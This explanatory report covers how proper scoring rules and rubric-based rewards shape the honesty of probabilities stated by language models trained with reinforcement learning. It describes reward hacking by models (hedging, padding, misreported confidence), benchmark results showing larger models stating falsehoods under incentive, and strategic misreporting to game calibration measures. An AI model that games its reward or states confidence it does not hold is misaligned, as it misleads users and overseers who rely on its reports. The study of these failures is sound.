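# Rubric-based rewards and proper scoring rules for training honest probabilistic reasoning

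## Stated probabilities and the two ways of rewarding them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can express its uncertainty as a number. It may answer "70%" when asked whether a bill will pass by June, or give a historical date with 95% confidence. Often it expresses uncertainty only in words, such as "probably" or "the evidence is mixed". Developers can shape all of these expressions through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces responses, some procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and an update to the model makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

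Training uses two kinds of reward for stated probabilities, rubrics and scoring rules. A rubric is a weighted checklist of desired features, and a judge, usually another language model, marks whether the response has each one. A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from the stated probability and the actual outcome. This report examines how each affects the honesty of the stated probability.

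### One question through training

A model might receive the question "Will the central bank lower its main interest rate at its March meeting?" along with news articles dated no later than 1 February. It reasons in writing, gives a short explanation and ends with a probability of 70%. After the meeting, the training program computes a reward. One common choice is the Brier reward, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the underlying measure in 1950. It is minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The 70% forecast earns −0.09 if the bank cuts the rate and −0.49 if it does not. The best possible reward is 0.

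Forecasts about past events can be scored without waiting for the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about past events that occurred after the model's original training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. The model saw only articles published before the forecast date. A separate language model, with access to later news but not to the forecasts, determined each outcome. The reward was the log reward, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The 70% forecast would earn about −0.36 if the bank cuts and −1.20 if it does not.

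A reward of −0.09 could be good or bad, depending on what other responses to the same question would have earned. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

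Suppose four sampled responses give probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the bank cuts, their average Brier reward is −0.075, and the update favours the 80% and 90% responses. If it does not cut, the average is −0.575, and the update favours the 60% and 70% responses. Each outcome therefore pushes the stated probability towards 0% or 100%. These pushes balance only over many questions, and under what are called proper scoring rules they balance at the honest probability. The update also applies to every word of a response, including the reasoning, so rewarding the final number changes which lines of reasoning the model tends to follow.

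### Belief, report and outcome

Honesty is defined here using three quantities. The belief, p, is the probability the model would assign given all it knows, whether or not it says so. The report, q, is the probability it states. The outcome, y, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A report is honest when it equals the belief (q = p), regardless of the outcome. For example, a model with a belief of 0.7 is honest if it states 70% and dishonest if it states 95%, even if the bank cuts and the 95% report receives a higher reward.

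The same notation covers confidence in an answer, with y = 1 if the answer is right. An answer already written is either right or wrong, so p measures the predictor's uncertainty about which it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about a settled fact.

Honesty in this sense is separate from accuracy, which is whether the belief fits the world. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. They put models in situations with an incentive to say something false, then asked about the same facts in neutral terms to find out what the models believed. Across 27 models of that time, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to make less honest statements (−0.60).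 Their test covers flat assertions. A stated probability can differ from the model's belief by much less, perhaps ten percentage points, which makes the dishonesty harder to catch.

Dishonest forecasts are hard to catch partly because a bad forecast has several possible causes. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting agents that search for their own evidence, distinguishes three probabilities: the one that all the available evidence supports, the one supported by the evidence the agent found, and the one the agent reports. It calls the shortfall from poor searching the information gap, and the remaining shortfall the reporting gap. The scheme does not include the agent's belief, which would fall inside the reporting gap. The agent may have misread its evidence, or it may have read the evidence well and stated some other number. Only the second is dishonest, and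 outcomes alone do not reveal which happened.

All this assumes that a model has a belief, a single number behind its various outputs, which is an idealisation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well it holds. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas (screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments). Some requests were for probabilities, others for decisions or bets. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the rest. For the most capable models it did, ranking cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and for the best of them one plainly stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent. Many, for instance, needed a higher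 probability before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet.

Other results are less encouraging. Smolin and Wilder sampled several chains of reasoning per case for two of the models they tested, and in those models about half the variation in stated probabilities for a given case came from which chain the model followed. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities collected in separate conversations frequently break the basic rules of probability, although stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue. A typical breach, used as an illustration in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024), is to give each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. Different ways of measuring a belief can also give different results. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language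 Models* (2026) compared the confidence models state with the confidence implied by the probabilities they compute for their own output, and found larger gaps in models trained to follow instructions.

So p is best read as the belief at the end of a particular chain of reasoning, and as an approximation that improves with the model. Honesty is still meaningful when beliefs are incoherent because, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, someone can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

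### Calibration and discrimination

Because beliefs are hard to observe, evaluators mostly compare stated probabilities with outcomes over many questions. They look for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

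Suppose three forecasters predict the same ten events, five of which happen. A flat forecaster says 50% every time. A sorting forecaster says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. An overconfident forecaster sorts the events the same way but says 95% and 5%.

| Forecaster | Reports | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
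| Flat | 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sorting | 80% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% for five, 5% for five | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.1825 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar forecasts. AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, counting ties as half. The Brier score is the Brier reward without its minus sign, averaged over the questions, so lower is better.

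A forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of an event is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same whether or not the event occurs. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of rain. Announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day passes the calibration test, but more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to the day.

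The Brier score mixes both properties, but it can be split into separate terms for them. In a group of forecasts that all equal q, where a fraction f of the events happen, the average score is f(q − 1)² + (1 − f)q², which rearranges to (q − f)² + f(1 − f). The term (q − f)² is miscalibration. As *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through, the average over all groups is miscalibration, minus a credit for how far the groups' frequencies spread around the overall frequency, plus a constant for how unpredictable the events were. For the overconfident forecaster this gives 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825. Exaggeration adds 0.0225 to the score, but the result is still much better than the flat forecaster's.

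Calibration and discrimination can also differ in language models. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a classifier had the best Brier score, but models trained by reinforcement learning were better calibrated. After training, calibration carried over to new subject areas, but discrimination did not.

Neither property is the same as honesty. If the flat forecaster's beliefs were 80% and 20%, its perfectly calibrated reports would all be dishonest. The overconfident forecaster may be sincere but wrong about how much it knows. Good calibration is some evidence of honest reporting, because if a model habitually inflated well-founded beliefs, events would happen less often than its stated probabilities. But this is evidence only about the model's reports on average.

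### One forecast, marked twice

Suppose the model's whole response to the interest-rate question is this:

> The bank has cut at four of its last ten meetings. Inflation fell again in January, and two board members have since spoken in favour of a cut. The weak currency is a reason to wait. Probability of a cut: 70%.

A judge with a small rubric might mark it as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
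|---|---|---|
| Gives a base rate from comparable past cases | 3 | Yes |
| Cites dated evidence | 2 | Yes |
| Names a consideration on the other side | 3 | Yes |
| Names news that would change the forecast | 2 | No |

The response earns 8 out of 10 rubric points, a reward of 0.8. This reward can be computed immediately and doesn't depend on whether the bank cuts rates. The Brier reward can be computed only after the meeting, and will be −0.09 or −0.49 depending on the bank's decision. It would be the same if the model had left out its explanation.

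Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to make marking explicit and repeatable. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add that the criteria should be separable and independently checkable. In practice, rubrics are longer than the one above and often specific to a single prompt. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes sets of 7 to 20 criteria that a language model writes for each question using an expert's reference answer. The judge can either mark each criterion separately, with the program adding up the weighted marks, or read the whole list and give one overall mark. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a plain right-or-wrong reward as a rubric with one criterion.

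Forecasts can be marked both ways at scale. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from human participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. GPT-4o marked every rationale on sixty patterns, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present, and the researchers also computed each forecast's Brier score. They expected some patterns, such as the use of past cases and base rates, to go with accuracy, and others, such as reducing a complex situation to a simple story, to go with error.

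A scoring rule needs an outcome, and a question has to be quite narrow to have a clear one. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the prediction market Polymarket, including whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press event that day. Broader questions can take years to resolve, as with a set released by Paleka and Sudhir that resolves in 2028. Many never resolve, such as whether a policy nobody adopted would have worked, or how strongly a body of conflicting studies supports a treatment. Training on past events removes the wait but doesn't help with questions that have no outcome. Rubrics work for these questions, and Wolfe gives the example of HealthBench, a test in which physicians write separate criteria for each medical conversation.

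A proper scoring rule doesn't assess the reasoning behind a probability. A model can reach 70% from base rates and evidence, or from a misreading that happens to give the same number, and the rule rewards both equally. A single outcome is also a very noisy measure of a forecast's quality. Karvetski and colleagues note that events a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 10% still sometimes happen, which makes a good forecast look bad. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

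Either reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Three distortions matter most for stated probabilities. Hedging is stating less certainty than the belief warrants, as when a model with a belief of 0.9 says 70% or writes "it is hard to say". Padding is adding text that earns reward without adding information, such as a paragraph of generic risks included to satisfy a criterion about opposing considerations. Misreported confidence is any gap between stated confidence and belief. It includes both hedging and overstatement, as when a model with a belief of 0.7 says 99%.

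## Why a proper scoring rule makes the honest probability the best report

Scoring rules that discourage hedging come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to predict the weather. He called choosing a forecast for its score "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score meant to remove the temptation to do so.

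Statisticians now call a scoring rule with this property proper. S(q, 1) is the reward for reporting probability q when the event happens, and S(q, 0) is the reward when it does not. A forecaster with belief p who reports q has an expected reward of p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0), the average of the two rewards weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each outcome is. The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected reward than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

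Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea back to at least I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the modern concept, in 1956.

If a scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, other reports can earn the same expected reward as the honest one. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 point when the outcome it called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise. If it believes an event has probability 0.7, every report above 50% has an expected reward of 0.7. Reporting 51% or 100% is as good as reporting 70%, so the rule gives the forecaster no reason to state its actual confidence.

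### The expected Brier reward

The Brier reward is minus the squared gap between report and outcome, so with belief p its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −q² + 2pq − p = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The report q affects the expected score only through −(q − p)², which is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. So for any belief p, the honest report is the single best report. The remaining term, −p(1 − p), is the expected penalty from uncertainty, which is the same for every report.

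In the interest-rate forecast, the belief is 0.7. An honest report of 70% has an expected reward of −0.21, and this penalty comes entirely from uncertainty about the outcome. Reporting 50% or 90% lowers the expected reward to −0.25, and reporting 100% lowers it to −0.30.

The honest probability is the best report, but the incentive to correct a small misreport is weak. The penalty is the square of the misreport, so small misreports reduce the average reward only slightly. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.75 loses an average of 0.0025 per question, while the reward on any one question varies by about half a point depending on the outcome. The average loss doesn't reach twice its standard error until the forecaster has answered about 1,340 independent questions.

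### The log and spherical rules

Many other rules are strictly proper, including the log reward, which Good proposed. With natural logarithms, the slope of its expected value with respect to the report q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the belief. The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p.

The spherical reward divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). If the report is drawn as an arrow with coordinates (q, 1 − q), this division scales the arrow to length one. For a given belief, the expected reward then depends only on the angle between this arrow and the belief's arrow, (p, 1 − p), and is highest when they point the same way, that is, when q = p.

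The table gives expected rewards for a belief of 0.7. Its last column, the linear reward, is simply the probability given to what happened.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 100% | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the belief is 70%, the expected Brier, log and spherical rewards are all highest for a report of 70%, but they penalise mistakes differently. The Brier reward falls equally for reports of 50% and 90%, since both are 20 points from the belief. The log reward falls more for the overstated 90% (0.15) than for the hedged 50% (0.08), while the spherical reward falls more for 50% (0.05) than for 90% (0.03).

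These differences would not affect what a forecaster who always reports honestly should say. But real forecasters are imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank them in different orders, even with unlimited data. They consider this unavoidable, so whoever picks the rule has to decide which errors matter most.

The rules also differ in how low a single reward can go. The Brier reward never falls below −1 and the spherical reward never falls below 0, but the log reward has no lower limit. If an event happens, the log reward is −4.6 for a forecaster who gave it 1%, −6.9 for one who gave it 0.1%, and negative infinity for one who gave it 0%. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, wanted upper and lower limits on scores for an app that trains people to forecast. Without them, one or two terrible predictions can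 decide a forecaster's total, and it may take many more questions to tell who is skilled.

A developer can bound the log reward by rounding reports below 1% up to 1%, and those above 99% down to 99%, before scoring. The rule stays proper but is no longer strictly proper at the extremes. For example, a model that believes an event is 99.9% likely gets the same reward for any report from 99% upwards.

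### Rewards that look fair and are not proper

The linear reward, which increases with the probability a forecaster puts on the truth, encourages exaggeration. If the forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.58, while reporting certainty has 0.70. For a belief p and a report q, the expected reward is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. This is a straight line in q, so a forecaster who thinks the event more likely than not does best by reporting 100%, and one who thinks it less likely than not does best by reporting 0%.

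Penalising the absolute gap between report and outcome, |q − y|, has the same effect as the linear reward, which is 1 minus that gap. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set this out in an exercise. The Brier reward squares the gap, which makes the honest probability the best report.

In *Scoring Rules*, a forecasting course text, Zhang and Ding show why the linear reward fails. Suppose a rule gives a reward of f(x), where x is the probability reported for the outcome that happened. For the expected reward to peak at the honest report, the slope of f must satisfy p·f′(p) = (1 − p)·f′(1 − p) for every believed probability p. The linear reward has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the two sides are equal only at p = 0.5. A slope of 1/x makes both sides equal to 1 and yields the log reward. A slope of 1 − x makes both sides equal to p(1 − p) and yields the Brier reward, up to a constant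 and a change of scale. Under both of these rules, each additional percentage point on the correct outcome adds less reward than the one before.

Developers often adjust rewards, and Waghmare and Ziegel note two adjustments that leave the best report unchanged: multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant, and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. For example, once an answer is given, a bonus for its being correct does not change the best confidence to state.

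Dividing the squared error by an amount that depends on the outcome can make a dishonest report the best one. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which measure how much of a reference forecast's error the forecaster has eliminated. The reference is usually the base rate. Suppose that rate is 40%, as it was over the central bank's last ten meetings, and a developer rewards each forecast with 1 − (q − y)²/(0.4 − y)². The squared error is divided by 0.36 if the bank cuts and by 0.16 if it does not. Errors therefore count more than twice as much when the bank does not cut, and a model that believes the probability of a cut is 70% does best by reporting about 51%.

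Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when they are built from a proper scoring rule. They cite Allan Murphy's 1973 finding that the benefit of hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, provided the skill score is a ratio of averages over all of them. The benefit does not fade this way when a reward is computed one forecast at a time.

### Savage's picture

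Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve, meaning a curve that never bends downwards, and every convex curve gives a proper rule. McCarthy stated this result in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends thinking about proper rules in terms of these curves.

If an honest forecaster believes an event has probability p, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a convex curve that falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 0 at p = 1.

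A ruler held under the rope so that it touches at 0.7 slopes upwards. It crosses the left edge of the graph at −0.49, which is the reward for a 70% report if the event does not happen, and the right edge at −0.09, which is the reward if it does. Every report corresponds to a ruler touching the rope at the reported probability, and its two rewards are where that ruler crosses the edges.

Each report fixes two payoffs, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. A forecaster's expected reward is the average of these payoffs weighted by their belief, so plotting it against belief gives a straight line for each report. Under a proper scoring rule, each line touches a convex curve at the belief equal to its report. The curve never falls below any of these lines, so a forecaster who believes the event has a 70% chance gets the highest expected reward by reporting 70%. Under the Brier score,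 written as a negative squared error, that report has an expected reward of −0.21, compared with −0.25 for a report of 90%.

Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve. Under any scoring rule, the expected reward for a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the event's probability. If the rule is proper, honest reporting earns the highest expected reward at each probability, so its expected rewards follow the upper edge of these lines. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex.

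In symbols, if G is the curve and G′ its slope, the rewards are

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version of this result. It requires only that rewards be finite, except that a forecaster may lose an infinite amount for giving zero probability to an outcome that happens. It also covers curves with corners, such as the V-shaped curve for a rule that awards one point when the outcome reported as likelier happens. Each arm of the V is straight, so all reports on the same arm share a tangent line and earn the same reward. Strict properness therefore requires a curve with no straight stretches.

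A proper rule penalizes small errors in the report most where the curve bends most sharply. People act on forecasts at different thresholds. A council might grit its roads whenever the chance of ice exceeds 10%, while an airline might cancel a flight only if the chance of a storm exceeds 80%. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, the loss under a proper rule is a weighted sum of the losses that people with every possible threshold would incur by acting on the report. The weight on each threshold is the curvature at that point.

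The Brier reward weights all thresholds equally. The log reward weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a 1% threshold gets about 25 times as much weight as a 50% threshold. The log reward therefore suits uses where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, and the Brier reward suits other uses.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A proper reward also encourages a model to learn more. Suppose a model starts with the base rate for rate cuts, 40%. If it reports that honestly, its expected Brier reward is −0.24. Now suppose that reading the news would move its belief to 70% half the time and to 10% the other half. Its expected reward after reading is the average of −0.21 and −0.09, or −0.15. The gain of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the size of the shift in either case.

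Over many forecasts, the same gain appears as the middle term in the split of the Brier score described earlier. Let w be the share of all forecasts that fall in a group, and let b be the fraction of all events that happened. With q and f again standing for a group's report and observed frequency, the split is

Brier score = sum of w(q − f)² − sum of w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

Forecasters call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, a lower reliability term is better, because it measures miscalibration.

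Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simple way to obtain the terms from three scores. These are the score of the original forecasts, their score after replacing each one with its group's observed frequency, and the score of the base rate alone. The reliability term is the improvement from correcting the forecasts this way. The resolution term is the corrected forecasts' improvement over the base rate, and the uncertainty term is the base rate's own score.

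Brier's data show that forecasts can have resolution without being well calibrated. In 85 forecasts of rain, the observed frequency rose steadily with the stated probability, from 7% in the lowest fifth of the scale to 50% in the highest. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but when they gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

He also scored ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. His score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice the score used here. On our scale, the forecasters scored 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and always giving a long-run rate of 20% would have scored 0.22. A forecaster with no skill therefore does best by stating the base rate, and one with some skill does better by using that skill.

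*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives reliability and resolution terms for proper scores in general, and shows that a better-informed forecaster gets more credit for resolution. A model that maximises a proper reward therefore has reason to look for evidence and to report honestly what it found.

### Why calibration error is a bad reward

Calibration is one part of a proper score. Rewarding it alone gives a forecaster no reason to say anything more useful than the base rate, because always stating the base rate already brings calibration error to zero in the long run.

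The problem is worse over a limited number of questions, because honest reports can score worse than dishonest ones. Suppose a model forecasts ten independent events and correctly estimates that five have an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. If it reports those numbers, its expected calibration error, averaged over the possible outcomes, is about 0.13. This error comes entirely from chance, since five events with an 80% chance will often produce three or five successes instead of the typical four. If the model reports 50% for all ten, its average error drops to about 0.10, because chance variation evens out more in one group of ten than in two groups of five. The Brier score correctly ranks the honest reports ahead, with an expected score of 0.16 compared with 0.25 for the flat ones.

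The gap can be far larger, as an example in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows. In that example, always saying 50% brings the error towards zero as the number of questions grows, while honest reports leave an error of at least one third. This can happen when the honest probabilities all differ and lie between one third and two thirds, because each forecast then forms its own group with an observed frequency of either 0 or 1. The paper finds that stating the base rate scores better than honest reporting on all previously known calibration measures, including smoothed versions designed to avoid this grouping problem.

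A forecaster who sees outcomes along the way can improve its measured calibration by misreporting later probabilities. Suppose it honestly gives 50% to heads on each of 100 coin tosses and 55 come up heads, which leaves it slightly miscalibrated by chance. If it then says 50% about ten events it knows will not happen, its record at 50% becomes 55 out of 110, or exactly 50%. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a similar strategy, in which a predictor uses later events with certain outcomes to cancel earlier sampling error. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) shows that the advantage over honest forecasting can grow with the number of forecasts. On one standard measure, an honest forecaster's total error can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's grows only as a power of the logarithm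 of that number.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected to calibration scores on similar grounds in 1985. He argued that over a short run they give a forecaster an incentive to set aside specific evidence and use the more predictable frequency of a broader class of events.

Researchers have since looked for calibration measures that do not penalize honest reports. One approach, which *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) develops for questions with several possible answers, squares the gap between reports and outcomes within each group. If the events in a group are independent, the expected square of the total difference between reports and outcomes is the square of the total difference between reports and beliefs, plus the sum of p(1 − p), where p is the believed probability of each event. The reports affect only the first term, and honest reports make it zero,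 so no other reports have a lower expected error. But overstatements and understatements within a group cancel, so reporting the group's average belief for every event can score equally well.

The same paper warns that when a model is trained to state confidence in its chosen answer, applying a truthful yes-or-no calibration measure to that confidence does not make the combined measure truthful. For forecasts made in sequence, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no calibration measure can be exactly truthful while also meeting basic requirements for telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Such a measure can only be approximately truthful. Calibration error is useful for diagnosing a model, but a reward also needs the resolution term.

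### What the theorem assumes

The derivation uses expected reward, so it applies to a forecaster who wants the highest reward on average. A forecaster who wants to finish first in a contest may do better by exaggerating their probabilities.

In training, the score is averaged over actual outcomes, while the forecaster in the theorem averages over its own belief. Waghmare and Ziegel cover this case too. A proper rule gives the best average score to forecasts that match the true probability given the available information. If a model believes 95% about events that happen 80% of the time, reporting 80% gets the best average reward. With enough data, training on a proper rule therefore pushes a model to correct its overconfidence, whether the error was in its belief or in its report.

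The reward must also use the real outcome. If the person or program resolving a question makes predictable mistakes, the best report is the probability of the recorded answer rather than the real outcome.

Finally, the derivation holds p fixed while q varies, so it assumes that the report cannot affect the event. But a widely read forecast that a bank will fail could start a run that makes it fail, and the probability of failure would then depend on the published number.

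## Which probability a checklist rewards

We can analyze a rubric the same way as a scoring rule, by comparing the expected reward of each possible report. The report with the highest expected reward depends on whether any criterion uses the outcome and on how the program combines the marks.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Criteria can come from experts, a language model, or a fixed list of principles that a developer applies to every prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also describes systems that revise the criteria as the trained model changes. When a language model writes a rubric, its instructions often resemble those in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), which require each criterion to allow a yes-or-no judgment, measure exactly one thing and fit the particular conversation.

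A judge then marks each criterion. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and its mark cₖ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the simplest reward is

R = (sum of wₖcₖ) / (sum of wₖ).

Some criteria describe faults, such as recommending the wrong drug, and developers handle these in two main ways. OpenAI's medical test HealthBench assigns each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A response's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative points for faults, divided by the total of the positive points, and any score below 0 is raised to 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each fault the response avoids and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring their signs.

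The two formulas can score the same response differently. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician asking for help with a haemophilia patient whose bleeding will not stop. The rubric gives 10 points for an early instruction to call for emergency help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response earned only the 7 points for fluids and lost 10, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25. HealthBench's formula turns this into 0, while the other formula gives 7/35, or 0.2. The HealthBench score would still have been 0 if the response had left out the fluids. This cut-off at zero will matter later for stated probabilities.

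### HealthBench and *Rubrics as Rewards*

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 marks the responses. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. One of the benchmark's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to provide more information. The rubric awards 5 points for appropriate hedging and 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice, but no later event will show whether such a response was right.

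*Rubrics as Rewards* used rubrics of this kind for training. Language models wrote the criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from reference answers, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The main comparison was a model trained on the same judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent evidence, because HealthBench answers are also scored against rubrics.

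A smaller experiment shows where the HealthBench gain came from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

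Using either a reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about eight points, and using both added another four. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. In a separate test, pitfall criteria made no difference to the overall score, possibly because a model writing a rubric cannot easily predict which mistakes will matter.

The case for rubrics is strongest when there is no answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the quality of a medical or scientific answer depends on several things, and no final answer or test suite captures them all. Chen and colleagues add that rubrics can complement right-or-wrong rewards even when an answer key exists.

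A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often when their research or reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. A judge who reads the reasoning can mark such errors directly.

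### Criteria that ignore the outcome

These advantages apply to the response as a whole, but a rubric that never uses the outcome cannot reward honesty in the stated probability.

Hold the rest of the response fixed and let R(q) be the rubric's reward for a report of q. If no criterion depends on the outcome, the response earns R(q) whether or not the event happens. A model with belief p therefore expects

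p·R(q) + (1 − p)·R(q) = R(q).

The expected score does not depend on the model's belief, so the same report is best whether the model believes the probability is 10% or 90%. A rubric of this kind therefore cannot be strictly proper, because a strictly proper rule would make 10% the only best report in the first case and 90% the only best report in the second.

If the criteria ignore the reported probability, every probability earns the same reward. Such a rubric is proper only in the trivial sense that it gives the model no incentive to report either honestly or dishonestly. If some criterion concerns the probability, the model earns the most by reporting whichever value the judge scores highest.

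Showing the judge the evidence does not change this. A judge who has read the news might favour 70% for the interest-rate question and 10% for another, so the highest-scoring report would vary sensibly between questions, but it would still follow the judge's estimate. A model that had noticed something the judge had missed would lose reward by reporting what it believed.

The number a judge rewards can also be plainly wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds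 that no trial existed. A response asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response explaining that the evidence supported no such figure scored 36. A model trained on this rubric would learn to answer 0.0% regardless of its own estimate.

A rubric can still improve forecasts when it is scored without the outcomes. Chai and colleagues trained a forecasting agent on a rubric that covered its searches, use of evidence, inferences, notes and probabilities. The judge, the language model GLM-5.2, had no access to the outcomes. The criteria included whether each probability had a defensible basis and whether changes to it reflected the evidence. On 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the Brier score fell from 0.192 before this stage of training to 0.151 after it.

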